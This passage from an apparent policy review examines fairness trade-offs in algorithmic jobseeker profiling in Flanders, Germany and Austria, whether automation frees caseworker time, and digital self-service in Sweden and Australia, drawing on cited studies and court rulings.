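A single cut-off can leave one group worse off even when the risk scores are accurate. Suppose an agency profiles 100 people from group A and 100 from group B. The software gives each person either a high score, meaning a 60% risk of long-term unemployment, or a low score, meaning a 20% risk, and both figures are correct for both groups. The agency flags everyone with a high score, which is 25 people in group A and 50 in group B.

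| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and stay unemployed | 15 | 30 |
| Flagged, but find work (false alarms) | 10 | 20 |
| Not flagged, but stay unemployed (missed cases) | 15 | 10 |
| Not flagged, and find work | 60 | 40 |
| False-alarm rate, among those who find work | 10 of 70 (14%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Missed-case rate, among those who stay unemployed | 15 of 30 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

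A flag means the same thing in both groups, since 60% of flagged people stay unemployed in each. But somebody from group B who is going to find work is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person from group A. The reason becomes visible if one splits the false-alarm rate into three factors:

false-alarm rate = (number who stay unemployed ÷ number who find work) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × share of the long-term unemployed whom the software flags

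The rate is 30/70 × 10/15 × 15/30, or 0.14, for group A and 40/60 × 20/30 × 30/40, or 0.33, for group B. The middle factor is the same for both groups. The first factor is larger for group B because its members have worse prospects, so the agency can equalise the two rates only by identifying fewer of the people in group B who will stay unemployed.

Flagging only 21 of the 50 people in group B with high scores would make the false-alarm rate about 14% in both groups. But the other 29 would go unflagged with the same score that gets someone in group A flagged, and about 17 of them would stay unemployed. The software would also classify fewer of the 200 people correctly, 70% instead of 72.5%. Zezulka and Genin (2024) describe the field as full of mathematical proofs that different notions of fairness conflict with each other and with accuracy, and this is a small example.

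### When a flag helps and when it harms

Whether group B has grounds for complaint depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they get a personal adviser and priority for useful courses, those flagged by mistake receive help they did not need. The people with grounds for complaint are then those who needed help but were not flagged. They make up half of the people in group A who will stay unemployed, but only a quarter of those in group B.

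Now suppose that the numbers in the table stay the same, but a flag closes off access to programmes, as profile III did in Poland. Half of group B loses access, compared with a quarter of group A. The 20 false alarms in group B are employable people whom the agency has written off, while the missed cases in group A are lucky because they keep their access.

When a flag sends jobseekers to a compulsory course, it helps those who gain from the course but burdens those who would have used the weeks to look for work. One therefore cannot always tell from the assignment rule alone whether wrongly flagging someone is worse than wrongly leaving them out.

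Researchers use the term "false positive" for opposite errors, which makes this harder to follow. In studies of long-term unemployment, it typically means a person flagged as high-risk who then finds work. In studies that predict re-employment, it means a person who was predicted to find work but did not. An agency that sends support to people with poor predictions wastes money on the first person and doesn't support the second, who needs it.

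### The Flemish trade-off

Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, compared how often a model that the Flemish employment service had recently developed wrongly classified jobseekers from different groups as high-risk. At the model's most accurate setting, jobseekers of foreign origin who went on to find work were 2.6 times as likely to have been misclassified this way as others who found work. The model also wrongly flagged older and disabled jobseekers more often.

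"High-risk" here meant likely to be unemployed for more than six months. The designers left sensitive characteristics such as origin out of the model, but this did little to protect anyone because the model still used closely correlated information, especially language skills. A simple traditional rule treated the groups less unequally than the model but was worse at predicting who would stay unemployed.

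Desiere and Struyven found that the model became more unequal as it became more accurate. Raising the threshold for classifying someone as high-risk reduced the inequality, because minorities then made up a smaller share of the people flagged. They developed a graph that plots accuracy against equity, so that policymakers can see the trade-off at each setting. Choosing between these settings is a political decision, which statisticians usually make by default when they pick the most accurate one.

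The figure of 2.6 is a ratio, so it would be the same if the model wrongly flagged 26% of one group and 10% of the other, or 2.6% and 1%, which would affect very different numbers of people. The consequences of a wrong flag were also mild at first. According to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023), the Flemish service had so far used the scores only to help caseworkers and managers decide whom to contact first. A jobseeker of foreign origin whom the model wrongly flagged would have received an unnecessary early call. The same ratio would matter far more if the service used the scores to ration training.

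### Three cut-offs in the German data

Germany's employment service relies mainly on caseworkers to assess people, so Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, built models it might use. They took a 2% sample of German labour market records, which contained 643,690 spells of unemployment from 2010 to 2016. Of these, 15.2% lasted more than a year. For each spell they calculated 157 predictors, such as age, education, past jobs and earlier unemployment, but left out gender and nationality. They trained four types of model on data up to 2015 and tested them on data from 2016. The four were ordinary logistic regression, a version that shrinks the weight of unhelpful predictors, a random forest, and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

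Gradient boosting did best, though not impressively. Of the 10% of spells it ranked as riskiest, 37.4% lasted more than a year, and these made up 29.2% of all the long spells in 2016. If the agency flagged the riskiest 25% instead, it would catch 57.6% of the long spells, but only 29.6% of the spells it flagged would last more than a year.

Kern and colleagues then asked who would get support under three assignment rules. Two of the rules support those at highest risk. The third, modelled on Austria's reported plan, supports the middle half of the ranking. The figures below are for gradient boosting and show percentage-point differences between groups' shares.

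| | Non-Germans compared with Germans | The same, among people with a high school diploma | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually unemployed for over a year | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Supported if the top 10% get help | −6 | −3 | +3 |
| Supported if the top 25% get help | −12 | −7 | +7 |
| Supported if the middle 50% get help | +23 | +19 | −3 |

Non-Germans go from clearly under-represented to heavily over-represented when help goes to the middle half of risk scores instead of the top quarter, even though the data, model and scores stay the same. They are 12 percentage points less likely than Germans to be in the top quarter and 23 points more likely to be in the middle half, so they must also be about 11 points less likely to be in the bottom quarter. This concentration in the middle explains the shift.

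The choice of model also affected the gap, though less than the rule did. When the riskiest quarter of jobseekers were supported, the gap for non-Germans ranged from −9 to −13 points under the three better models, which predicted about equally well. It was +1 under ordinary logistic regression, the weakest of the four. Training the models only on data from 2015, in the hope that more recent records would reflect less past discrimination, made little difference.

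These gaps are differences in shares, and they do not show that anybody was wrongly left out. Kern and colleagues chose not to compare error rates because they wanted a single measure for rules aimed at different parts of the ranking. The outcome is also a problem, because a spell ends in these records when somebody leaves the register, whether or not they have a job. If non-Germans more often give up on the agency without finding work, the models would rate them as low-risk, and a rule for high-risk people would then miss some of those whom the agency had already failed. Kern and colleagues also had no data on how fairly German caseworkers assess people, so the study can't show whether jobseekers would be treated more equally if software replaced caseworkers.

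Kern and colleagues tested the claim that software treats like cases alike. For each spell of unemployment, they looked up the five most similar ones and checked whether they had the same classification. On a scale where 1 means that they always did, gradient boosting scored 0.93 when the top tenth got support, 0.89 for the top quarter and 0.77 for the middle half. They conclude that targeting the middle treats similar people less consistently. The difference is partly due to group size. Flagging people at random would score 0.82 for a tenth of them, because most pairs of people would both go unflagged, but 0.63 for a quarter and 0.50 for a half. Allowing for those baselines, the rule for the middle half still does worst, but by less than the raw scores suggest. It would be expected to do somewhat worse, because it has two cut-offs that can separate similar people instead of one.

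### Austria's three groups

The Austrian case turned these questions into a public dispute. From 2016 the Austrian employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), developed a system to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. The system was officially called AMAS and widely known as the AMS algorithm. The AMS piloted it from the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for all its advisers from January 2021.

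The system used each person's age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, regional labour market, time since registration and citizenship (Austrian, EU or other). It made a short-term and a long-term prediction from these and sorted people into groups by the results. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) gives the boundaries between the groups.

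| Group | Prediction | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | Over 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months | Fewer measures, as these people should find work anyway |
| Middle | Everyone else | The most support |
| Low chances | Under 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next 24 months | Referral to outside providers |

Accounts differ on how much support the low-scoring group would have lost. Achterhold and colleagues write that it would have received no support measures from the AMS itself. The trade news site PPC Land, reporting on a later court ruling, says the group would still have had access to 90–95% of measures, but not to expensive specialised training. In both accounts, a low score limited access to support, but the policy PPC Land describes is much milder than the one critics attacked.

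The AMS favoured jobseekers with middling prospects because programmes are expensive and, its supporters argued, do little for people with very good or very bad prospects. Zezulka and Genin object that nobody had shown this, because predicting who will stay unemployed does not measure how much a programme would help.

Most of the public anger concerned gender. In a version of the short-term model whose weights the AMS released, being a woman or a non-EU citizen lowered the predicted chance of work. So did care duties, which the system could record only for women. Defenders said the model merely reflected the harsh reality of the labour market, in which women do most of the caring.

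The short-term prediction determined only the boundary between the high and middle groups. Suppose a man has a 68% chance of work in the short term and a woman with the same record gets 64%. He goes into the high group and she goes into the middle one, where she can get more support. The published deduction for women would therefore have helped her. It would have pushed women out of programmes only if the long-term model had a similar deduction, which might lower a woman's score from 27% to 23% and put her in the low group. Critics were right that the design could turn disadvantage in the labour market into less support, but the published weights did not show that it would.

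Achterhold and colleagues later ran the model on data about young jobseekers in Vienna. It misclassified more than 30% of them, which the researchers consider too many for practical use, and it tended to wrongly place women in the high group. The model predicted that these women would find work, but they did not find enough of it, and they would have had low priority for support in the meantime. It made this error despite its deduction for being a woman, so removing gender from the formula might have made the error more common. Most of the methods the researchers tried for correcting bias made the results fairer with only a modest loss of accuracy. Their data cover young people in one city, so the errors may well differ among older women, whose care duties and interrupted careers were central to the debate.

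### Advisers in the Austrian courts

The AMS always maintained that its advisers would decide. Under its guidelines, an adviser had to discuss the computed chances with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then choose the right group. The model did not include motivation, addiction, debt or housing, so advisers were supposed to consider these. According to PPC Land, the software could not overwrite an adviser's correction, someone in each regional office checked doubtful results, and offices monitored corrections so that they could step in if advisers routinely accepted the software's results. In Poland, by contrast, the ministry monitored caseworkers who disagreed with the computer.

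In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the AMS found a proper legal basis for it. The authority argued that no statute allowed such profiling and that advisers might adopt the scores without examining them. That could breach Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which generally forbids decisions with serious effects on a person if they rest solely on automated processing. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020, reasoning that advisers made the final decision.

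Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment three years later. It followed a European Court of Justice ruling on credit scores from two weeks earlier, which held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the person who receives it draws heavily on it. The Austrian judges reasoned that giving an adviser the formal last word did not by itself make the system lawful. If the score in practice determined a jobseeker's group, it was an automated decision, and they found no provision in the employment service's statute that would permit it. But the lower court had not established how advisers used the scores, so the judges sent the case back.

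Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court ruled in favour of the AMS again on 1 September 2025. The court held that the advisers' role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", given their training, their duty to correct wrong scores and the checks on them. It ruled out a further ordinary appeal, but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

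Eurofound writes that the decision supports the continued use of the system, but the AMS had already deleted almost everything in autumn 2020 because the ban also covered the stored data. AMS head Johannes Kopf put the cost of the deletion at around €2.5 million. After the ruling, he said the AMS would not revive the system, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

The courts ruled on data protection, not on whether the model treated women or foreigners unfairly. Their finding about advisers rests mostly on guidelines, training and controls, because compulsory use of the model never began. Polish caseworkers could also change any profile, but they changed fewer than 4%. Austria's safeguards were better designed to encourage disagreement, but it is unknown whether they would have worked with a full caseload.

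### What a caseworker can repair

People who argue about whether jobseekers are treated equally often have different standards in mind. Equal procedure means that the same recorded facts lead to the same decision. Equal error rates mean that, among people with the same eventual outcome, such as finding work, members of each group are equally likely to be misclassified. Equal access given need means that people with the same need for support have the same chance of getting it. Equal shares, which Kern and colleagues measured, are a cruder standard than any of these because they ignore differences in need.

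Caseworker discretion cannot make procedures equal, and Amsterdam and Sweden show how it undermines equal procedure. At most, a caseworker can correct the record so that two jobseekers no longer get the same treatment when the software wrongly classes them as alike.

Caseworkers can do little about unequal error rates, because each sees one client at a time and does not know the false-alarm rate for migrants or how to change it. A caseworker can avoid an individual mistake, for example by noticing that a client has been promised a job. But if she notices such things more readily in people who share her language, the gap between groups will grow. The people who choose the model, the cut-offs and the corrections for bias can address the difference in error rates.

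Error rates are an awkward target in any case, because successful help changes them. Suppose the flagged people in the example get support, which helps a third of those who would otherwise have stayed unemployed find work. Long-term unemployment falls from 30 to 25 in group A and from 40 to 30 in group B, which halves the gap. Yet the 15 people who found work now count as false alarms. The false-alarm rate rises from 14% to 20% in group A and from 33% to 43% in group B, so by this measure the system has become less fair.

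Zezulka and Genin argue that before agencies introduce a system, they should try to predict whether it will widen an important inequality, such as the gap between women and men in long-term unemployment. In a later paper, they argue that accuracy need not conflict with a fair distribution of such outcomes, although it does conflict with some definitions of a fair prediction.

Discretion can help most with access to support. If the rules allow it, a caseworker who learns of a debt or an eviction that the model ignores can get the person support they would have been denied on their score alone. Austrian advisers could have moved such a person to another group. But this helps only people whose difficulties come out in the interview, which favours those who speak the language well and are willing to talk about their debts. Caseworkers may also even out the shares of different groups sent to programmes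 without improving access for those in need, as they may have done in Sweden by sending more natives.

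## Does automation give caseworkers more time for clients?

A caseworker can learn about a client's debts or eviction only if there is time to ask. Agencies often promise that software will provide this time. It will take over routine work and save staff hours, the hours will go to clients, and the clients will do better. These steps multiply, so a failure at any one of them cancels the others:

benefit to jobseekers = hours saved × share of those hours spent on clients × benefit per hour

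Suppose software saves an office 100 hours a month. If managers cut 50 of those hours from the budget, and staff spend another 30 correcting the software's mistakes and answering questions about it, 20 are left for clients. Whether that time helps clients depends on how caseworkers use it.

Most of the evidence on how much time automation saves caseworkers comes from interviews in offices that automated. Offices that gained or lost caseworker time for reasons unrelated to software provide the evidence on how that time affects clients.

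### Faster decisions in Trelleborg

The closest well-studied example of automation is social assistance in Swedish municipalities, which is separate from the national employment service whose profiling tool Rambjer studied. Municipalities pay this means-tested benefit as a last resort, and many recipients are unemployed people without unemployment insurance. Almost all municipalities also run job centres. Municipal caseworkers have traditionally both checked people's finances and helped them towards work, so automating the checks could give them more time to help. But deciding on a payment is easier to automate than choosing a training course.

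Trelleborg was the first Swedish municipality to automate some of these decisions. Before their study of digital discretion there, Ranerup and Henriksen (2019) interviewed two politicians, four managers and two caseworkers and read the municipality's documents for *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*. Trelleborg wanted to cut the time an application took from about a week to one or two days. It reported that 97% of applicants got a decision within a day in 2015.

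The software robot cannot have caused this, because it only started deciding social assistance cases in spring 2017. By then Trelleborg had moved the cases from social services to its labour market agency, opened a help desk in the town hall and put the application form online. It had also stopped asking every applicant for documents such as bank statements, and normally checked one application in ten instead. These changes alone could explain most of the gain in speed.

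By August 2017 the robot, with help from caseworkers, handled about 70% of applications and decided 41% of those, or about 29% of all applications. Caseworkers still dealt with every rejection. The municipality said that automation reduced its administrative costs, but the study gives no figure for the hours saved or for how staff used them.

Applicants did get a meeting about work, often the day after they applied. One manager said the method had increased employment in Trelleborg, but the manager was responsible for the reform and made no comparison with similar people elsewhere. Even if the claim is right, the early meetings may have mattered more than the robot. Ranerup and Henriksen acknowledge that insiders may take a favourable view, and they did not interview applicants. One politician conceded that not everyone wanted the plan for becoming active in the labour market, "but they get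 it anyway".

### More applications or more meetings

How saved time is used depends largely on what managers want it for. In 2021 researchers interviewed 17 managers, caseworkers and other staff in two Swedish municipalities with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants each, which they called Västerby and Sydstad. Both had automated social assistance to save time, but they used the time differently.

In Västerby, caseworkers spent the time saved by automation mainly on more applications. The municipality wanted to process applications quickly and get people to its job centre. Its robot suggests decisions, and first-time applicants no longer meet the caseworker who handles their money. Ideally they see a job coach within a day, whereas before the reform it could take several weeks. One caseworker said they each now had 150–170 households, compared with perhaps 30 in other municipalities. With 160 working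 hours a month, that would mean about one hour a month per household instead of more than five.

Västerby's clients did not necessarily get less attention overall, because the municipality now had fewer caseworkers and more job coaches. One coach described having "luxury time" with clients, with no need to discuss their finances. Caseworkers liked being able to reject an application without a meeting that might turn into a conflict. That makes their work easier, but rejected applicants lose the chance to explain themselves in person.

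Sydstad set a target for caseworkers to spend 30% of their working hours on meetings and other contact with clients. Staff reported that this time had increased. However, the software robot mainly copied online applications into the case management system, and one caseworker said that the robot itself had made no difference. Caseworkers mostly credited the decision to stop routinely asking for all of a client's documents, a change that an agency could make without any software. Some had been nervous about this, but they found it easier to build relationships with clients once they no longer had to doubt clients' papers.

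The target also took away some of caseworkers' discretion over how to use the time they had gained with clients. They felt they had to see every client once a month, whether or not the client needed it. One caseworker wanted to keep in touch with some clients by email and meet them only every third month. When staff asked what the extra meetings were for, managers told them they would work it out as they went along.

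Staff in the two municipalities described the gain mainly as handling more applications or holding more meetings, which are easier to count than improvements in service. Lipsky had expected this, arguing that demand for a public service grows when its capacity does, and that managers tend to choose volume over quality because they can measure volume.

Staff may also have already been spending some of the hours that software "saves" on clients. Andersson, Hallin and Ivory (2021), in *Unpacking the digitalisation of public services*, followed a project in another Swedish municipality that automated applications for safety alarms, which are mostly for elderly people. One official goal was to give staff more time for "other qualified work tasks", but neither the documents nor the managers specified these tasks. To prepare for the robot, case officers wrote each step of their work on a sticky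 note. Nobody wrote a note about supporting clients or calming them down, although the officers did both. Officers comfort clients while handling routine applications, so a project that automates this work can also remove the comfort and record the time as saved.

### When clients can write at any time

Digital contact with clients can take up caseworkers' time as well as save it. In Norway, jobseekers can write to their counsellor at the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV). Frontline workers there told Løberg (2020), in *Efficiency through digitalization?*, that electronic communication saved them time but also made them more available to clients. One said, "We have become very available and it takes a lot of time."

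Løberg argues that easier contact can raise demand for the service, because asking a question now takes the client almost no effort. Suppose a phone call takes a counsellor 15 minutes and a written reply takes five. If one message replaces each call, the counsellor saves ten minutes per call. If three messages replace each call, the saving disappears, and with four the counsellor spends five minutes more than before.

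This extra time isn't wasted if the messages solve problems sooner, but it goes to the people who write most, who may not be the ones who need the most help. Løberg's argument rests on interviews rather than counts of messages or minutes, so it shows how digital contact could increase the workload but not how often it does. Calls to NAV's national contact centre have become fewer but longer, perhaps because people now sort out the easier questions themselves. If so, staff time per call will rise even when the technology works as planned.

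Breit, Egeland and colleagues (2021) found in *Digital coping* that frontline workers in employment assistance coped with the demands of being more available by handing responsibilities over to clients through digital platforms. This would appear as time saved in the agency's records, although some of the work has moved to the jobseeker.

NAV's strategy of handling contact digitally wherever possible was supposed to free time for close follow-up of vulnerable clients. The Norwegian Board of Health Supervision's *Nationwide survey on the accessibility of social services provided by NAV* found that many users could get in touch more easily, but people who couldn't use the digital channels had worse access. The Board regards the limited opening hours of NAV offices as a direct consequence of the strategy. Offices may use the hours they are closed to drop-in visitors for longer appointments,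 but people who used to come in without an appointment have lost that contact.

### The value of one meeting

Even if caseworkers spend some of the saved time on clients, it might do little to help them. Comparing jobseekers who had many meetings with those who had few would not show whether meetings help, because people who stay unemployed longer have more meetings for that reason alone. Schiprowski (2020), in *The Role of Caseworkers in Unemployment Insurance*, avoids this problem by studying the effects of unexpected caseworker absences in Switzerland.

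Schiprowski's data cover 379,358 people who became unemployed between 2010 and 2012 and their 2,250 caseworkers. Jobseekers had about four meetings in their first six months of unemployment, averaging 40 minutes each. The records list every planned meeting, so if none of a caseworker's meetings took place for several days in a row, the caseworker was probably absent unexpectedly, for example because of illness. Schiprowski compares people who had the same caseworker at different times. For 2.9% of them, the caseworker was absent for more than a week during their first six months. Neither the jobseekers' characteristics nor the caseworker's workload predicted when this would happen. Absences that came too late to matter showed no effect, as they should if the method works.

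| Effect of a caseworker's absence | Change per jobseeker |
|---|---|
| Meetings with their own caseworker | 0.47 fewer |
| Meetings with a replacement | 0.23 more |
| All meetings | 0.24 fewer |
| Time unemployed (average 218 days) | 5.5 days longer |

Dividing 5.5 days by 0.47 meetings gives about 12 days of extra unemployment, or 5%, for each lost meeting with the jobseeker's own caseworker. The true figure could plausibly be from about 3 to 20 days. The share of people who left unemployment for a job, instead of giving up the search, did not change.

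Colleagues replaced about half of the lost meetings, so the effect of losing one outright should be larger. If a meeting with a colleague helps as much as one with the usual caseworker, dividing the extra days of unemployment by the 0.24 meetings that nobody replaced gives about 23 days per lost meeting. Absences also affected other caseworkers' clients in the same office, because the remaining staff had more to do. When an office's absence rate rose by ten percentage points, clients of caseworkers who were present had 0.057 fewer meetings and stayed unemployed for 1.3 days longer. This is also about 23 days per lost meeting, but the margins of error are so wide that the close match may be chance.

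These are large effects for 40 minutes of conversation, but adding a meeting may not shorten unemployment by as much as losing one prolongs it. People whose appointment is cancelled may feel let down, unlike people who were never offered one. Schiprowski also expects each further meeting to help less than the one before.

The benefit seems to depend heavily on the caseworker. Schiprowski ranked caseworkers within each office by how quickly their other clients left unemployment. Losing a meeting with a caseworker from the better half prolonged unemployment by 30 days, while losing one with a caseworker from the other half made no difference. Meetings with the weaker caseworkers may still have been useful, because their replacements were better on average, which seems to have offset the loss of a meeting. The programmes that the better caseworkers assigned did not explain their success, so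 Schiprowski attributes most of it to personal qualities and counselling styles.

Chance may exaggerate this contrast, because a caseworker's rank depends on the same clients with whom her affected clients are compared. If those clients happened to find work quickly, she ranks as productive and her affected clients look slow by comparison. But the differences that Cederlöf and colleagues found between Swedish caseworkers also support it. Replacing the weakest quarter of caseworkers with average ones would shorten unemployment by about 10%, according to Le Barbanchon, Schmieder and Weber's 2024 review, *Job Search, Unemployment Insurance, and Active Labor Market Policies*. An hour of freed time therefore helps clients more with some caseworkers than with others, and an agency will gain less from saved hours if it assigns them without regard to who is good at counselling.

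### Extra meetings and smaller caseloads

Several countries have tested extra meetings by offering them to randomly chosen jobseekers. Le Barbanchon and colleagues summarise the results, which vary with the timing and purpose of the meetings.

| Country | What the experiments changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Timing and frequency of meetings | Early individual meetings raised employment; programmes designed to put pressure on people did not |
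| Germany | Offered meetings to people under notice who had not yet lost their jobs | More meetings, but no fewer people became unemployed and they found work no faster |
| United States | Invited new benefit claimants to an eligibility check, in some programmes with counselling | All programmes shortened time on benefits; those with counselling also raised employment and earnings in the first year |

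In the United States, part of the drop in time on benefits came from people who missed the meeting or whom the agency disqualified there. Programmes that only checked eligibility had short-lived effects. The most successful programme, in Nevada, included counselling, and its gains in employment and earnings lasted up to eight years.

The German meetings may have come too early, before many people needed help. Other research in the review found that jobseekers search slightly harder just before a meeting and then ease off. Meetings worked better if they ended in a formal agreement about the search or if the caseworker referred the person to a vacancy. Sydstad's monthly meetings have no clear purpose, so they look unpromising.

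An agency that saves hours may prefer to give each caseworker fewer clients and let caseworkers decide how to use the time. Germany's employment agency did this by hiring 490 more caseworkers in 14 of its 779 offices, an average of 35 per office. Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues report in *Do lower caseloads improve the performance of public employment services?* (2016) that unemployment in those areas fell, people were unemployed for less time and more of them found work again. In an earlier version (2011), they calculated that lower benefit spending covered the cost of the new staff after about ten months.

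The agency did not choose the 14 offices at random, so *Do More Placement Officers Lead to Lower Unemployment?* (2009), a preliminary version of the study, matches them with other offices and compares how unemployment changed in the two groups. This is weaker than a random draw, because the chosen offices might have improved anyway. But the German study has an advantage over comparisons of individual jobseekers because it measures local unemployment. If caseworkers only helped some people get jobs that others would otherwise have taken, individual outcomes would improve while local unemployment stayed the same. Local unemployment fell, so the extra caseworkers must have done more than that, unless the people who missed out on those jobs lived in neighbouring districts.

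With the new caseworkers, the German offices found additional vacancies and intensified the search for work, but they also monitored jobseekers more closely and imposed more sanctions. The study cannot show how much each of these contributed. A jobseeker who is sanctioned because a caseworker has time to check the file has received more attention, but hardly the kind people mean when they promise that automation will give caseworkers more time for clients.

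*The Impact of Lower Caseloads in Public Employment Services on the Unemployed* reports on a randomised trial in Austria. Jobseekers whose caseworkers had fewer clients got more meetings, job offers and programme places, and also more sanctions. They were unemployed for less time, partly because they started jobs sooner and partly because more of them left the labour force in the following two years. Women and foreigners spent more time out of the labour force as a result. Wages in the new jobs were no different. Le Barbanchon and colleagues describe the overall gain in employment as small.

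The Austrian trial was a success in terms of unemployment duration and public spending, and an earlier version of the paper, *More Caseworkers Shorten Unemployment Durations and Save Costs*, concludes that lower caseloads are cost-effective. The same result may be a loss for a woman who stopped looking for work under closer supervision, depending on whether she wanted a job and what she lives on now. A shorter time on the unemployment register doesn't indicate either.

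### Minutes saved by a language model

None of this research tested assistants built on language models, the newest kind of help for staff. The Swedish robots copy data and apply fixed rules. The newer assistants can draft letters, summarise a long file before a meeting or write up notes afterwards, which rule-based software could not do well. Like the robots, they are meant to give caseworkers more time for clients, and the same three steps apply.

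If a software assistant saved each caseworker 20 minutes a day, after subtracting the time spent checking its output, the caseworker would gain 400 minutes over 20 working days. That is enough for ten meetings of the Swiss length, so a caseworker with 120 clients could meet each of them one more time a year. If every extra meeting shortened unemployment by 12 days, the ten meetings would save 120 days of unemployment a month. This is optimistic, because the 12-day estimate comes from cancelled meetings, and extra meetings probably have a smaller effect.

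The agency could also easily cancel out this gain by raising caseloads. Twenty minutes is about 4% of a 7.5-hour working day, so an increase from 120 to 125 clients per caseworker would use up nearly all of the saved time. Staff could still truthfully report that the assistant saved them 20 minutes a day, but their clients would get no more time than before.

An automated assistant might help clients without saving any time. If it takes notes during a half-hour meeting, the caseworker can look at the client instead of the screen. It might also do harm, for instance if its summary leaves out an eviction and the caseworker relies on the summary instead of opening the file. A survey about minutes saved would not measure either effect.

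To measure the effect on jobseekers, an agency could give the assistant to a random half of its caseworkers, keep caseloads equal, count the meetings and follow clients' employment for at least a year. The trial would need a great many clients. One more meeting a year is roughly half a meeting in six months, about what Swiss jobseekers lost when their caseworker was absent. That loss changed their time in unemployment by 5.5 days, plus or minus nearly four days, even with some 11,000 people affected. A pilot in a few offices can show within weeks whether staff finish their paperwork sooner, but it will usually be far too small to show whether the assistant helped anyone find a job.

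## Does digital self-service empower jobseekers or leave them without help?

Agencies can free much more caseworker time by moving jobseekers to digital self-service than by giving caseworkers an assistant that saves them 20 minutes a day. Some jobseekers who use self-service never speak to an adviser. Supporters say self-service gives jobseekers more control, while critics say it makes them do a caseworker's work without a caseworker's expertise.

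### What jobseekers gain and what they take on

Jobseekers can use a website at any hour and without travelling. Considine and colleagues suggest that this may especially help people in regions with poor transport, and that migrants may benefit if the service is in their own language. Jobseekers with fewer appointments also have fewer chances to lose their benefit by missing one.

Self-service also makes people less dependent on one caseworker's attitude. Contractors paid by results tend to concentrate on the clients who are easiest to place and do little for the rest ("creaming and parking"). A website can show every client the same vacancies and courses. Some people who qualify for help are too ashamed to claim it, and a website may put off fewer of them.

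The promise of less supervision is harder to believe. Jobseekers who no longer explain themselves to an adviser may still have to account for their job search on a dashboard, an arrangement that the researcher Casey has likened to "digital dole parole". This supervision is less personal but not necessarily lighter. An adviser who hears that a child was ill can overlook a late report, but software can do so only if its designers allowed for that situation.

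The opposing argument is that jobseekers may lack the means to use this freedom. A caseworker knows which programmes exist, who qualifies and which deadlines matter. Jobseekers who take over that work need a device, an internet connection and the skill to use them, and they also need to know what to ask for. A woman who has spent 20 years in one warehouse may find 50 courses on a website and have no idea which ones lead to a job. She has more choice than before, but she may have no more influence over what the service does.

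Jobseekers who cannot manage online often turn to relatives or charities. They depend on these helpers' goodwill, as they did on the caseworker's, but the helpers may know little about the rules.

### Two pictures of the Swedish jobseeker

In 2014 the Swedish employment service began a reform called the Renewal Journey, meant to make digital services everyone's first choice by 2021. *When the Client Becomes Her Own Caseworker* (2022) examines how local offices received it. Wallinder and Seing spent 15 weeks observing two offices in 2017 and interviewed 39 caseworkers and six managers there and at a third office.

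The managers saw jobseekers as competent people whom the agency had coddled. One wanted to hand cases back to customers and let them "become grown-ups". Another spoke of closing "the warm shelter", since this was supposedly the only Swedish agency where people could still walk in and get personal guidance. They also appealed to equal treatment, arguing that if each caseworker looks after "her own" clients, what a client gets depends on the caseworker.

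Most caseworkers described clients who would struggle with digital self-service. One said at a staff meeting that the reform was designed for the 25% who could take care of themselves. Another still received activity reports on paper. A third had clients who could not look after their personal hygiene, and asked how they were supposed to manage their unemployment through an app. Caseworkers thought people with long illnesses or social problems needed to talk to the same person each time, because explaining everything again to a stranger was too hard.

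When the caseworker brought up the 25%, a manager replied that the others were capable too and should not be underestimated. Another manager pointed to a suburb where a high share of people had chosen to register themselves when they got the chance. This is a fair point against caseworkers who judge people's abilities from the clients they see most. But registering is a single task with a clear end, and doing it is weak evidence that someone can plan a job search alone for a year.

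Both groups also had their own interests. Head office had built remote service into its budget calculations, so managers had to make it work. Caseworkers feared for their jobs and drew much of their satisfaction from personal contact. But some welcomed booked appointments and self-service because they would no longer have to face difficult clients who walked in with all sorts of questions.

Wallinder and Seing conclude that self-service makes clients their own caseworkers and risks pushing vulnerable people further from work. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. They did not interview jobseekers or observe their meetings, and the digital systems were not yet fully in use. The study shows what staff expected and how differently two groups in the same office saw the same clients.

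Municipal services raise a similar issue. *The distant, the capable and trustworthy, and the digitally skilled* (2025), by Nordesjö and Scaramuzzino, examines the client roles that arise when Swedish municipalities automate decisions in social assistance and activation, the work of getting recipients into jobs. The roles in the title fit the municipalities discussed earlier. Västerby keeps new applicants at a distance, Sydstad trusts clients without routinely checking all their documents, and Trelleborg's online form requires digital skill. Honest applicants benefit from being trusted, but a capable, honest person who cannot use the form fits only part of the role.

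### Who goes online in Australia

Australia has gone further than Sweden in removing advisers. After a trial, it began serving job-ready people mainly online in April 2020, when the pandemic sent hundreds of thousands of new claimants to the system. The current service, Workforce Australia Online, replaced that one in July 2022. It had 156,287 participants in October 2023, according to a presentation published by WAPES (2023), the world association of public employment services.

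*Online Employment Services Evaluation 2020* (Cai, Barber and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the 2020–2022 service for the employment department. New claimants first answered the Job Seeker Classification Instrument's questions online. Those with a high risk score went to a contracted provider with advisers, while those with a low score stayed online and could take a short test of their digital skills.

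The software then took over several of an adviser's tasks. It generated a job plan, which people had to accept within two days or risk having their payments suspended. A dashboard counted their job applications, usually 20 a month, and showed what they still had to report. The website also listed vacancies, linked to subsidised courses and suggested jobs that might suit a person's skills. Anyone who got stuck could ring a contact centre.

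People could opt out and move to a provider at any time. The service transferred most of those still enrolled after 12 months, and could transfer those with three demerit points for breaking the rules. It also used further online reviews at four and eight months to check whether people were coping.

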